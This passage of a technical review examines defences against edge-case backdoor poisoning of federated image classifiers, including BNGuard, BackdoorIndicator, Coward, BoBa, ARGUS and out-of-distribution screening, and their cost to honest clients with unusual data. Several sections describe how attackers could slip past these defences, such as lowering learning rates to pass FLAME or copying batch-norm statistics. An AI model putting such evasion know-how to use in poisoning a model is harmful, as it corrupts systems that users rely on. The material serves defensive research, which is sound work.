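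So an attack that changes brightness only slightly may still be noticed. But a Southwest plane has much the same sky, contrast and outline as the planes honest clients already have, and the four summary numbers average over all of these. I expect BNGuard to do much worse on such photographs, unless the attacker shrank them in a way that left them unusually sharp or blurred.

The original experiment could not have used BNGuard, because Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had no batch normalisation. Dao and colleagues' edge-case attack worked best on handwriting, for which they used LeNet, a small, old design that has no batch normalisation in its standard form.

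Xu and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who knows about the defence. Their two variants of the disguised attack differ only in how the attacker obtains the clean model to imitate. An attacker who knew about BNGuard could copy the running averages from that clean model into the malicious one, so that the four numbers the server reads would look normal, though a black-box attacker couldn't do this. Swapping the averages after training might damage the backdoor, but the attacker could avoid this by holding them at the clean model's values during training.

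### Planting a task and checking it afterwards

BNGuard inspects the returned models without changing how they are trained. In *BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024), the server instead changes the model before sending it out, so that honest and malicious training affect it differently. Li and Dai also wrote *Chameleon*.

They were reacting to how easily an attacker can get past filters that compare updates. In one of their tests on non-IID CIFAR-10 data, honest clients used a learning rate of 0.05, and the attacker could evade FLAME just by using a lower one. FLAME caught every malicious update when the attacker's rate was 0.055, but only 39% at 0.04 and none at 0.01, where the backdoor's success rate still reached 83%.

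Their method relies on an effect that one backdoor has on another. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to mislabel cars in front of striped walls, then stopped and planted a pixel pattern with the same target label. At first the new backdoor hardly seemed to help the old one survive. Once they corrected for the running averages, which the new images had shifted, it helped considerably. The server can use this effect as follows:

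1. It takes images from outside the task, such as handwritten characters for a CIFAR-10 model, gives them random labels from the task's list and briefly trains the current model on them.
2. It sends the model to the clients, who train as usual.
3. It restores the running averages from the planting step in each returned model, then measures how many of the planted images still get their planted label, one class at a time.
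4. It discards a model if the score for any class is above a threshold.

Training by honest clients should make the model stop giving the planted characters their planted labels. If a client trains the model to label Southwest planes "truck", this should help the model keep its "truck" label for the characters planted with that label.

Li and Dai argue that every backdoor image is out-of-distribution relative to the target class. An edge-case image such as a Southwest plane may fit CIFAR-10 as a whole but not its truck class. BackdoorIndicator therefore doesn't require the attacker's images to look unusual for the whole task, whereas BNGuard does.

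### Why honest clients fail the test

This method can flag honest clients because neural networks often give foreign images an arbitrary label with high confidence. Suppose the server plants 1,000 characters, 100 for each label. An honest client holds mostly birds, and after training, its model labels 97% of all characters "bird". About 97 of the 100 characters planted as "bird" will therefore match their planted label. With a threshold of 95%, the server discards the client, even though its model has not retained the planted labels.

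Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Coward*, found this bias in honest clients' models. Some classes approached or passed the 95% threshold even when the server had planted nothing. Planting made the bias stronger and less stable, so the class a client's model favoured changed from round to round. They blame the random labels, which can teach the model to label two similar characters differently.

In tests by Li and colleagues, BackdoorIndicator discarded 23% to 31% of honest updates on CIFAR-10 and 46% to 58% on EMNIST. On CIFAR-10, it discarded 14% of honest updates when the server planted pictures from CIFAR-100 and 57% when the server planted random noise. Li and colleagues were proposing a competing method, but an independent test on edge-case images found an even worse problem.

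In that test, by Dao and colleagues, BackdoorIndicator caught 99.2% of the malicious updates on CIFAR-10, but it seems to have discarded almost all the other updates too. Only 13.6% of the updates it discarded were malicious, close to the roughly 15% that a server would get by discarding every update in those rounds.

The edge-case attack still succeeded 24.4% of the time, about half the rate under plain averaging. Few malicious updates got through, so some of these successes could be mistakes the model would have made anyway. The test doesn't show whether Southwest-style images preserve the planted labels, because a detector that rejects nearly every participant will catch the attacker either way. The much lower figures from Li and colleagues suggest that the settings matter, so tuning the detector might improve its results on edge cases.

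### A planted task that honest clients should keep

Coward reverses the test. Li and colleagues found that backdoors with different target labels interfere with each other. When they planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network and then added a second with a different target label, the first one's success rate fell steadily. It fell much less when they trained the network on clean images instead of adding the second backdoor.

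The server can therefore plant a harmless backdoor of its own, which Li and colleagues call a watermark, and discard updates from clients whose training destroys it. For a CIFAR-10 model, they used 1,000 handwritten characters and gave each kind a fixed label, so every "0" might be labelled "airplane". The server also slightly warped a fifth of the characters and trained the model to label these "ship". When a client returns its model, the server restores the running averages from the planting step and checks how many warped characters the model still labels "ship". If fewer than 5% get that label, the server discards the update.

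Under this rule, a high score now counts in the client's favour, so it matters less if a model gives foreign images confident but arbitrary labels. This bias can still hurt an honest client if it pulls nearly all the warped characters towards some other label. Li and colleagues found that this seldom happened, because the model had learned to link the warping itself with "ship".

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with one malicious client among 100. Each cell gives the percentage of malicious updates caught, followed by the percentage of honest updates discarded.

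| Attack | FLAME | BackdoorIndicator | Coward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel pattern, mildly non-IID data | 99.0 / 33.4 | 97.5 / 23.0 | 99.0 / 3.9 |
| Pixel pattern, strongly non-IID data | 62.0 / 37.5 | 93.0 / 31.0 | 99.0 / 9.6 |
| Faint pattern, norm-limited update | 12.0 / 31.8 | 92.0 / 34.1 | 97.5 / 4.2 |

The last row uses the projection method that Wang and colleagues used for edge cases, but with a different kind of trigger. FLAME caught fewer malicious updates than discarding the same number of updates at random would have, while both methods that plant a task caught more than 90% of them.

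Li and colleagues didn't test Coward on edge-case images, and their closest test used a semantic backdoor. Coward caught 98% of the malicious updates and the backdoor's success rate was zero, but the server also discarded 11.9% of honest updates, compared with 7.3% when the backdoor's trigger was a pixel pattern. With a different watermark pattern, the share of honest updates discarded in the semantic backdoor test rose to 17.3%.

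This is encouraging, but an edge-case backdoor might disturb the watermark less. The attacker is caught only if the watermark is damaged so badly that its score falls below 5%. A small update that teaches the model to mislabel a small group of planes may not change how it labels most of the warped characters.

Li and colleagues fixed the attacker's label at "airplane" and tried each of the other nine labels for the watermark, but they report no result for the case where the two labels are the same. They say that backdoors that share a label tend to preserve each other. If the server chose "truck" for its watermark, an attacker who labels Southwest planes "truck" might therefore pass the test easily. The server could reduce this risk by changing the watermark's label from round to round.

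In tests, an attacker who knew how Coward works tried to guess the watermark's label and planted a similar watermark alongside the backdoor to keep its score high. When the attacker changed its guess every round, Coward caught only 62.5% of its updates. However, the attacker's watermark interfered with its backdoor, whose success rate in the shared model reached just 22.9%, compared with 91.2% without a defence.

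Li and colleagues say that a planted watermark can partly carry over from characters to the main task's pictures, in which case the model might also classify a warped photograph as "ship". They limit this by penalising large changes to the model during planting. An operator would presumably also want to check that the watermark was gone before releasing the model.

### Inferring which classes a client holds

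The methods that plant a task avoid comparing clients. Another approach is to make the comparison fairer. In *BoBa* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), the server estimates how many pictures of each class a client holds, then compares that client with others that have a similar mix of classes.

The estimate uses the last layer of the network, which turns a list of activations into one score per class. When the network trains on a picture of a bird, it raises the weights behind the "bird" score and lowers those behind the others. Adding up the changes for each class gives an indicator

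$$I_s = \sum_j (y_j^s - p_j^s)\, o_j$$

where $y_j^s$ is 1 if picture $j$ has label $s$ and 0 otherwise, $p_j^s$ is the probability that the model gives this label, and $o_j$ is the sum of the activations entering the last layer. These activations can't be negative in the networks that Jiang and colleagues consider, so each picture pushes up the indicator for its own label and pushes down all the others.

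Suppose a client has eight pictures of planes and two of birds, the model gives each of ten labels a probability of 0.1, and $o_j$ is 1 for every picture. The indicator is $8 \times 0.9 - 2 \times 0.1 = 7$ for planes, $2 \times 0.9 - 8 \times 0.1 = 1$ for birds, and −1 for every other class. The server never sees the pictures but can tell from these values that the client has many planes and a few birds.

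The server then forms one group per class from clients that seem to have enough pictures of that class. A client can belong to several groups, but Jiang and colleagues aim to make the groups equal in size and to put every client in the same number of groups. Otherwise, colluding attackers could pretend to have pictures of every class and outnumber honest clients in several groups.

Within each group, the server finds each client's nearest neighbour by cosine similarity. A client's weight in the average grows exponentially with the number of times it is another client's nearest neighbour. A client that is a nearest neighbour five times gets about 148 times the weight of one that never is.

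Jiang and colleagues tested six attacks on four datasets. On average, a quarter of the selected clients were malicious. None of the attacks used edge-case images. The success rates in their table for BoBa go up to 0.9%, although their abstract puts the rate below 0.1%. An attacker who distorted the estimate and claimed to hold every class succeeded only 0.04% of the time.

An edge-case attacker could mislead the estimate unintentionally. If the model gives a photograph of a Southwest plane a 5% probability of being a truck, labelling it "truck" adds 0.95 to the truck indicator, ignoring differences in the activations. A real truck that the model recognises with 95% confidence adds only 0.05. At the start of training, one mislabelled plane therefore adds as much as 19 such trucks, and the server would probably group the attacker with clients that hold many trucks. The attacker's update might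 stand out in that group because it also pushes planes towards "truck", but Jiang and colleagues' experiments don't test this.

BoBa also adjusts only for differences in the mix of classes. A Swedish archive and an American one may hold the same number of each digit but send very different updates because the handwriting differs. BoBa would group them together, and the Swedish archive could look like the outlier even if all its labels were correct.

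The estimate also weakens privacy. In a federation of hospitals, the classes might be diagnoses, so the server would learn roughly how many patients each hospital has with each diagnosis.

### Reconstructing the trigger

*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARGUS, a detector designed for networks without a server. It is meant to infer from a returned model what triggers its backdoor.

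For each label, a participant searches for a small patch that makes a neighbour's model give that label to the participant's own pictures. If a patch works often enough, the participant asks the neighbour's other contacts what they found. They tend to find similar patches if the model has a backdoor, because they are all recovering the same trigger, whereas each finds a different, random-looking patch if the neighbour merely has unusual data. The participant rejects the model only if enough of the contacts found a patch similar to the participant's.

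When CIFAR-10 data varied strongly between participants (non-IID), those who relied on their own search rejected 82% of the models they received. With the cross-check, they rejected 14%, about the same as if they had known who the attackers were. Two attackers among 16 participants succeeded 6.9% of the time, down from 78% without a defence.

This approach is unlikely to detect an edge-case backdoor, because there is no patch to reconstruct. The model mislabels a Southwest plane because of the plane itself, and there may be no small square that makes it label a picture of a frog as a "truck". Biswas and colleagues say that their search cannot find semantic triggers, and they leave open how such triggers would work in networks without a server.

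## Screening the images themselves

A company that trains a classifier on its own machines can inspect the training images, but a federated server can't see them. Whoever runs the finished classifier can inspect every image it is given to label. A federated operator could also build a screen into the clients' software. This might stop a black-box attacker, who doesn't alter the software, but a white-box attacker would remove the screen.

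### Two ways to score an image

An OOD detector gives each image a score for how unfamiliar it looks and flags those beyond a threshold. Many detectors reuse a classifier that someone has already trained. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an image lies from the nearest class. Like an attacker's density test for choosing rare images, the method starts from the outputs of the classifier's last hidden layer, $f(x)$. It averages them over the training images in each class $c$ to get the class's centre, $\mu_c$, and computes one covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which describes how images in every class vary around their own centre. The score is the negative of the squared distance to the nearest centre, so low scores are suspicious:

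$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c)$$

The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to differences in features that vary widely among ordinary images. Suppose two unrelated features have variances of 1 and 9, and an image differs from the nearest centre by 3 on both. The first difference adds 9/1 = 9 to the squared distance and the second adds only 9/9 = 1. The score is the negative of the total, −10.

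Lee and colleagues tested the score on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using photographs of house numbers as the foreign images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary pictures, the basic version caught 54.5% of the house numbers. Combining scores from several layers and slightly altering each image to raise its score increased this to 96.4%.

The other method needs only the scores that the classifier computes for its labels. The usual measure of confidence is the probability of the top label, which depends on the gaps between the scores and ignores their level. With three labels, scores of 10, 5 and 5 give the top label a probability of 98.7%, and so do scores of 6, 1 and 1. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) use a quantity that keeps the level:

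$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the score for label $i$, and $T$ is a constant that we can set to 1. The detector flags an image if $-E(x)$ is at or below a threshold. In the example, $-E$ is 10.01 for the first image and 6.01 for the second. Liu and colleagues show a similar pair of real images, a CIFAR-10 picture and a house number. The classifier's confidence was 1.0 for the picture and 0.99 for the house number, but $-E$ was 11.19 and 7.11.

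### How well detectors do

Researchers mostly report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a random out-of-distribution (OOD) image a higher abnormality score than a random normal one. Random guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%.

They also report FPR95, which has two incompatible meanings. Liu and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of normal images and report the share of OOD images that the detector also accepts. By this measure, the energy score lowered the average from 51% to 33% on CIFAR-10. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead sets the threshold to catch 95% of OOD images and reports the share of normal images that the detector flags. An FPR95 of 20% therefore means that the detector misses one in five OOD images under the first definition, but wrongly flags one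 in five normal images under the second.

For CIFAR-10, the benchmark's near-OOD images show other kinds of object, such as bottles and apples, while its far-OOD images show digits, textures and scenery. Two methods illustrate current results. *AOE* (2026) trains the classifier with outlier images, and *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a large model that matches images with text. The table shows AUROC in per cent.

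| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to the nearest class, tested by Zhang and colleagues | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Energy, tested by Zhang and colleagues | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| *AOE* | 95.6 | 97.0 | – | – |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, one OOD dataset per column | 91.8 | 100 | 84.2 | 96.7 |

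Near-OOD images are harder to detect in every row. On ImageNet this is partly because Zhang and colleagues sorted the datasets into near and far by how hard they were to detect.

High scores can also come from a detector that has learned to recognise the test set. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted a simple detector to a network's features using half of an OOD dataset, then tested it on the other half. Its AUROC was 98.9% on ImageNet and 94.5% on CIFAR-100. When they tested it on an OOD dataset it had never seen, the figures fell to 91.7% and 74.7%. The CIFAR-100 figure is below the 80.8% they got from a score that uses no OOD data. An operator who tunes a detector on digits and textures can't assume it will flag an unfamiliar airline.

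Some backdoors use the same kind of images as these benchmarks. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) tests a method that inspects finished models, and it plants the backdoors by adding a group of CIFAR-100 images to one CIFAR-10 class. A company screening that training set would face the near-OOD task in the table.

Zhang and colleagues count an image as OOD only if it belongs to none of the classifier's categories, so a Southwest plane is in-distribution for CIFAR-10 because it is an airplane, and a Swedish 7 is in-distribution for a digit reader. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often detectors flag such edge-case images. Tests on artificial triggers don't either, because the Southwest photographs are unaltered, whereas a trigger alters the pixels of a clean picture, as *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized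 Embeddings* (2024) points out.

Nobody seems to have published an AUROC for the Southwest or ARDIS images. The closest evidence is the density comparison by Wang and colleagues, in which the ARDIS digits scored well below MNIST's. A result for ARDIS would depend on the version. *Scaling Unsupervised Multi-Source Federated Domain Adaptation through Group-Wise Discrepancy Minimization* (2025) uses one that matches MNIST's format, as the 2020 attack did, and another that keeps the original grey backgrounds and noise. A detector trained on clean white digits on black would probably score the second as far more unusual.

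### Why most flagged images are clean

Suppose a company has 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, and a detector that flags 80% of the poisoned images and 5% of the clean ones. It flags 80 poisoned images and 2,495 clean ones, so only about 3% of the flagged images are poisoned. For half of the flagged images to be poisoned, the detector would have to flag only about 0.16% of the clean ones.

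This is a good detector by current standards. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% at a 5% false-alarm rate corresponds to an AUROC of about 96%, roughly what *AOE* achieves on near-OOD images. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector with an AUROC of 84%, like the distance score in the table, would catch only about 41 of the 100.

Lowering the threshold to catch more of the poisoned images also flags more clean ones. *AOE* has an FPR95 of 17.4% on near-OOD images. If that figure follows the benchmark's definition, catching 95 of the poisoned images would mean flagging about 8,700 clean ones.

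The company could delete everything the detector flags. In the first example, that would leave 20 poisoned images among 47,425. If no correctly labelled Southwest planes remain, those 20 might still be enough to teach the model to mislabel such planes.

Having someone look at the flagged images works better. At five seconds each, checking all 2,575 takes about three and a half hours, compared with 69 hours for the whole set. The reviewer would also see about 31 poisoned images per 1,000 checked, compared with about two per 1,000 chosen at random. Two could pass for ordinary labelling mistakes, but 31 planes from one airline labelled "truck" would be hard to explain that way.

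### Rare images and wrong labels

The reviewer can do this because a poisoned edge-case image is both rare and mislabelled. A density score measures only the rarity. The table shows what an ideal version of each check would do.

| Training image | Density score | Label check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary plane, labelled "airplane" | Passes | Passes |
| Ordinary plane, labelled "truck" | Passes | Flagged |
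| Southwest plane, labelled "airplane" | Flagged | Passes |
| Southwest plane, labelled "truck" | Flagged | Flagged |

The density score can't separate the last two rows, however well it measures rarity.

A program could check labels to some extent by measuring an image's distance to the class named on its label instead of to the nearest class. Suppose ordinary images lie within a squared distance of 25 of their own class, and a Southwest plane labelled "truck" is 30 from "airplane" and 90 from "truck". Its distance of 30 to the nearest class is only slightly unusual, but its distance of 90 to the labelled class stands out.

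This depends on a network that recognises the image, and it may not recognise edge cases. Networks trained on MNIST tend to classify Swedish 7s as 2s, so a Swedish 7 may lie far from both "1" and "7". The program would then flag correct labels in an unpoisoned archive. If the network was itself trained on the poisoned images, it may have learned to give them the wrong labels.

People can check the labels of most edge cases, which by definition are easy for a person to classify. But they need to see each picture at a reasonable size, and it must have a correct label, which the photographs of Cretan costume lack. The check also fails if the employee who changed the labels is the one who reviews them.

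### Poisoning a natural subgroup

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence on this kind of attack in centralised training. In the paper, the attacker can add training examples but can't see the company's data or change its training software. The attacker trains a similar network on similar data, sorts the images into 100 clusters by their last-layer features, and picks one cluster. They then add images from that cluster to the company's training set, all with the same wrong label.

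On CIFAR-10, they attacked a large pre-trained network, adding about as many mislabelled images as the target cluster had clean ones. Fewer than 150 mislabelled images in a training set of 25,000 raised the error rate in the worst-hit cluster by 74 percentage points. The average rise across the five worst-hit clusters was 62 points, while accuracy on everything else fell by about 1.3 points. A typical cluster would be affected less. The attack was much weaker, at about 16 points, when the attacker used a different type of network to find the clusters.

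An edge-case attack on centralised training would probably need fewer mislabelled images, because the training set would contain almost no similar images with correct labels for them to outnumber. Jagielski and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

They also prove that some learners can't resist poisoning. The theorem concerns two-class problems in which the data fall into $k$ separate groups and the learner chooses each group's label from that group's examples alone. With $n$ training examples, an attacker can always use at most $n/k$ poisoned ones to reduce the learner's chance of returning the classifier it would have learned from clean data to less than half. The smallest group has at most $n/k$ examples, so the attacker can add one wrongly labelled example for every correctly labelled one in it. The learner then can't tell which half is correct. With 50,000 images in 1,000 groups,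 50 poisoned images are enough.

Real networks don't classify strictly group by group, and in the experiments some clusters were hard to attack. The theorem also covers only defences without human input. A person can resolve the ambiguity by looking at the pictures and seeing which half of the labels is right. Jagielski and colleagues suggest a carefully labelled validation set as another solution, but whoever builds it has to guess which subgroups an attacker might choose.

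Automatic data cleaning gave mixed results. The researchers tested TRIM on a network that classifies faces by gender. TRIM repeatedly trains a model and drops the examples that the model fits worst, and they gave it the exact number of poisoned examples to remove. With two mislabelled faces for every correctly labelled one, TRIM eliminated damage of 48 percentage points in the worst-hit group and cut it from 31 to 6 in the next, but in another group the damage rose from 24 to 26. With SEVER, which looks for outliers in the examples' gradients, the damage was 17 or 18 points in all four groups they report. A group with 40 training images would have only about 35 test images, so differences of several points could be due to chance.

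TRIM can also make things worse by removing correctly labelled points. In a small artificial example, one group had 30 mislabelled points and 20 correctly labelled ones. The model learned the wrong label, so it fitted the correctly labelled points badly and TRIM removed them. In an edge-case attack, mislabelled images would be the majority from the start, because the only labels for the rare images are the attacker's.

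Activation clustering, a defence that looks for odd clusters in a network's internal outputs, suffered from the base-rate problem. In one test it found all of the roughly 40 poisoned faces, but it flagged about 1,800 images, or 25.7% of the training set. Removing all the flagged images lowered the damage only from 22 points to 19 and reduced accuracy elsewhere by 3.8 points. Another method, spectral signatures, removed 15% of the data and found 45% of the poisoned faces. On film reviews it found 13% of the poisoned examples, slightly fewer than deleting 15% of the data at random would have.

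### Refusing the rare input

A company that misses the poisoned images in training can still run an OOD detector on each picture submitted to the classifier and decline to label the unfamiliar ones. If the detector rejects every picture of a Southwest plane, the backdoor has no effect. This also works for a model from federated learning, since the detector needs only the new picture and some clean images to set the threshold.

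The detector shouldn't rely on the backdoored network, however. Suppose an unpoisoned classifier gives a Southwest plane a score of 6 for "airplane", 3 for "truck" and 0 for the other eight labels. Then $-E$ is about 6.1, and a detector that flags values below 8 would flag the plane. If the attack raises the "truck" score to 10, $-E$ becomes 10.0 and the detector accepts the plane as familiar. Distances between features may also shrink, since training can move the planes' features in among those of the trucks. A separate network that the attacker couldn't influence would avoid this. Nobody seems to have tested either arrangement on edge-case images.

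A new picture also comes without a label to check, so the detector can only test whether the picture is rare. Refusing rare pictures can harm honest users more than the attack would. The backdoor for Swedish 7s affects one digit in ten, but a detector that treats old Swedish handwriting as rare will probably refuse the other nine as well, so an archivist would get no reading for most of the register. If one picture in 10,000 shows a Southwest plane, a detector with the earlier error rates will usually refuse the plane, but also about 500 ordinary pictures in every 10,000.

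Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal system would accept a known object in an unfamiliar style and label it correctly. They found this a serious challenge for every method they tried. Detectors that got better at it would help the archivist if the classifier were clean, but if it were backdoored, they would let the Swedish 7 through and the classifier would read it as a 1.

An archive can pass a refused page to a person, but a car whose classifier refuses a traffic sign still has to act. Where people label the refused images, their labels can gradually reduce the number of refusals. Lee and colleagues showed that their method can add a new class without retraining, by computing the new class's centre and updating the shared covariance. An operator could add a centre for Swedish 7s this way, using a clean network and a few dozen examples that someone has checked by eye.

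## What filtering costs honest clients with unusual data

An archivist can ask a person to read a page of Swedish 7s that a detector rejects, but if a federated server rejects the archive's updates, the shared model never learns the handwriting. Wang and colleagues suspected that the defences that stopped their attack were also rejecting updates from honest clients, and they ran three experiments to check.

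### Why honest and malicious updates look alike

Suppose one number in each update measures how training changed the model's response to Southwest paint, with positive values pushing towards "truck" and negative ones towards "airplane". Most clients have no photographs of Southwest planes, so their number is 0. The attacker sends +3. An honest client sends −3 because it has correctly labelled Southwest photographs that the model has been getting wrong. Both are 3 away from most clients, so a filter that measures only distance scores them equally.

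The two updates point in opposite directions, so the server has enough information to separate them. But the operator can't tell which direction is correct from the updates alone, because they don't show that Southwest planes are airplanes.

The honest client sends −3 only because the model was misclassifying its photographs. The honest clients most likely to look suspicious are therefore those whose images the model classifies least accurately.

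### Southwest and WOW planes

In the first experiment, Wang and colleagues divided the Southwest photographs between the attacker and ten honest clients, then counted whose updates the server accepted. Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, never picked one from the attacker or any of these ten clients. The ten made up 5% of the federation, so random choice would have picked them about 25 times in 500 rounds, the usual length of these runs.

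The number of images each client held may also be a reason, along with the rare photographs themselves. An equal split would have given each of the ten clients about 71 extra images on top of an average of 250. Clients with more images tended to send longer updates, which Krum penalises.

Multi-Krum, which discards only the worst-scoring updates and averages the rest, occasionally accepted these clients, but only when several of them were in the same round. This may be because it discards a fixed number of updates per round. If the server allows for one attacker, that number is one, so when two clients with Southwest photographs are in the same round, Multi-Krum must accept at least one of them. A given client of this kind would share a round with another about 35% of the time.

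The same quota makes Multi-Krum discard honest clients' updates even when nobody is attacking. The attacker took part in one round out of ten, so every update discarded in the other nine came from an honest client.

In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 at random among 90 clients, all of which took part in every round. They gave one honest client 588 extra, correctly labelled pictures of planes from WOW, a former Icelandic airline with purple aircraft. An attacker then spent 50 consecutive rounds training on Southwest planes labelled "truck". Krum kept the backdoor out, but it also rejected the client with the WOW planes, and the model classified those planes poorly. Without a defence, the model learned both the WOW planes and the backdoor.

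To measure fairness, Wang and colleagues divided the lowest accuracy on any client's data by the highest:

$$\text{AP ratio} = \frac{p_{min}}{p_{max}}$$

The AP (accuracy parity) ratio is 1 if the model is equally accurate for every client and 0 if it gets everything wrong for some client. The even split gave each client about 556 ordinary pictures, so WOW planes made up just over half of the unusual client's data. If a model got 80% of ordinary pictures right but only 30% of WOW planes, its accuracy for that client would be about 54%, and the ratio would be 0.68.

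The ratio covers only clients in the federation, and no honest client in this experiment had images of Southwest planes. A model that labels every Southwest plane "truck" could therefore still score 1, although it would be unfair to anyone who later photographed one.

Krum keeps one update per round, so it also rejected almost all the other clients. They lost little, because their pictures were random draws from the same pool, and training on any one client's data improved the model for all of them. Only the client with the WOW planes had pictures that no other client could supply.

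The third experiment used added noise, which excludes nobody but still cost the most accuracy on the Southwest planes.

Rejecting honest clients can also help the attacker, because training on correctly labelled rare images erases the backdoor. In ten rounds of the first experiment, the server would have received about five updates from honest clients with Southwest photographs and one from the attacker. The attacker gains nothing if the filter rejects all six. But if a white-box attacker keeps the malicious update short enough to pass while the filter rejects the other five, the honest updates can't correct it. This is probably how Krum strengthened the norm-limited attack in the second experiment by Huang and colleagues.

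### How often filters reject honest clients

Two papers measured the share of honest updates that filters reject. Both call this the false positive rate, a term that other papers use for malicious updates that get through. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a filter of the same name, simulated 20 clients, four of them malicious, on four image datasets. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026), which proposes a filter called FedMAST, simulated 100 clients on CIFAR-10, with ten taking part in each round and between one and four of those malicious. In both papers, the clients' data were non-IID and all the attacks used artificial triggers rather than edge-case images.

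| Filter | Honest updates rejected, Abacha and colleagues (%) | Honest updates rejected, Subramanian and colleagues (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-Krum | not tested | 51 |
| FLAME | 31–32 | 18–26 |
| AlignIns | 6–58 | 52–65 |
| Snowball (shortened version) | 88 | not tested |
| FedSurrogate | 1–9 | not tested |
| FedMAST | not tested | 4–24 |

FLAME's rate in the first column hardly changed across four datasets and three attacks, which suggests that a setting determined it, not the clients' data. If FLAME always kept a bare majority of 11 clients, all of them honest, it would reject five of the 16 honest clients, or 31%. On CIFAR-100, main-task accuracy averaged 57% with FLAME and 70% with plain averaging, although the noise FLAME adds could explain some of the difference.

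Subramanian and colleagues found that the rejections fell largely on the same few clients, which makes these averages matter more than if the rejections were spread evenly. Across their six main experiments, FedMAST rejected five of the honest clients 69% of the time, compared with 13.5% for honest clients overall. In a test with more varied data, it rejected five honest clients 83% of the time and the others 19%.

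The five clients in that last test had an ordinary mix of classes. The most common class made up 43% of their images, compared with 46% across the federation, so something else about their data must have set them apart. FedMAST also carries over some of each client's scores between rounds, which could keep a client under suspicion once its updates have looked odd. An operator who watched only main-task accuracy would probably have missed this, because accuracy fell only from 95.7% before the attack to 95.3% at the end.

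Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, studied a form of training that enlarges updates from the honest clients for whom the model does worst, to give them more influence. A norm-based filter rejected 22% to 36% of the updates from the worst-served fifth of honest clients, depending on the dataset, and caught only 61% to 69% of malicious updates.

They also measured what happens when the operator expects too many attackers. Their own filter, allowed to reject up to four updates per round, preserved at least 84% of the honest clients' intended influence when there were four attackers. With no attackers, the figure fell to 61% because the filter rejected honest clients' updates to fill its quota, though accuracy hardly changed.

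### From simulated clients to real groups

In most of these experiments, the researchers created artificial clients by dividing up a public dataset. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, used data from real hospitals instead. One dataset contains skin lesion images from six centres. With no attacker present, Multi-Krum gave no weight to one centre that held about 10% of the training images. Accuracy averaged over lesion types fell only from 49.6% to 48.0%, but the lowest accuracy for any single centre fell from 43.8% to 36.8%. With Krum, overall accuracy was 23.2%.

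Centered clipping, which shortens distant updates instead of discarding them, stayed within 0.3 points of plain averaging on both measures. This fits the idea that much of the harm comes from excluding clients outright. When Malkani left individual centres out of training, accuracy on the missing centre's patients fell by up to 42 points.

Clients with unusual data can be large or small. On heart-disease records, the filters gave the least weight to a Swiss hospital with 30 training patients, the smallest of the four hospitals. On the skin images, the median and the geometric median cut the largest centre's influence to less than half an equal share. The smallest centre's accuracy rose from 77% to 91% under the geometric median.

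Results from six centres and a simple model can't show what would happen in other federations, and none of Malkani's attacks was a backdoor. The simulations show even less about groups of people. Wang and colleagues worried about ethnic groups and uncommon handwriting, but they measured fairness using pictures of aircraft. More than half of one client's dataset was WOW planes, whereas a phone usually holds pictures of many things, so it is unclear whether updates from people in a minority would stand out as much.

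The number of clients in each round also matters. In a round of ten, a group that makes up 5% of clients usually has one member or none. In a round of 1,000, it would have about 50, and a server that discards only the ten most distant updates would accept at least 40 of the group's updates. A server that keeps only the largest cluster might still reject all 50.

### Ways to reduce the cost

One approach is to compare clients only with others that hold similar data. Jiang and colleagues designed BoBa, which groups clients by their estimated mix of classes, partly to avoid removing "novel benign clients". This should help a client that stands out because most of its images show birds. It would probably not have helped the five clients that FedMAST kept rejecting, since their mix of classes was ordinary. BoBa also gives little weight to an honest client whose data resemble no other client's,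 because it gives more weight to clients with close neighbours.

The filter in *FUSE* has a similar limit. It compares each update with reference updates that the server computes from 20 trusted images per class. It rejected at most 10% of updates from the worst-served honest clients and caught at least 86% of malicious updates. But its guarantees assume that all honest clients' 7s come from the same distribution, and a Swedish archive's 7s come from a different one.

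FedSurrogate gives flagged clients a second check, based on their behaviour over several rounds. If they pass, it readmits them at 70% of the normal weight. For the rest, the server takes the layers in which clients differ most, replaces them with the same layers from a similar trusted client, and counts the result at 30%. This keeps every client in the average, but if the server wrongly flags a client with rare images, the layers it replaces could be those that had learned to recognise them.

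A server can also avoid judging updates individually. In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), randomly chosen clients test each new shared model on their own data, compare its errors in each class with those of earlier models, and vote on whether to keep it. If they reject the model, the server discards the whole round, so no client is excluded merely because its update is far from the others. The method also works with secure aggregation. It detected up to 100% of attacks, with false alarms below 5%, even though none of the voters held backdoor images.

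The attacker in those tests tried to replace the whole model in one round, which can change its errors on ordinary pictures. An edge-case attacker who works in small steps may cause no visible change. Voters who hold Southwest photographs would be more likely to notice, but if they make up 5% of clients, a panel of ten would include at most one of them about 90% of the time.

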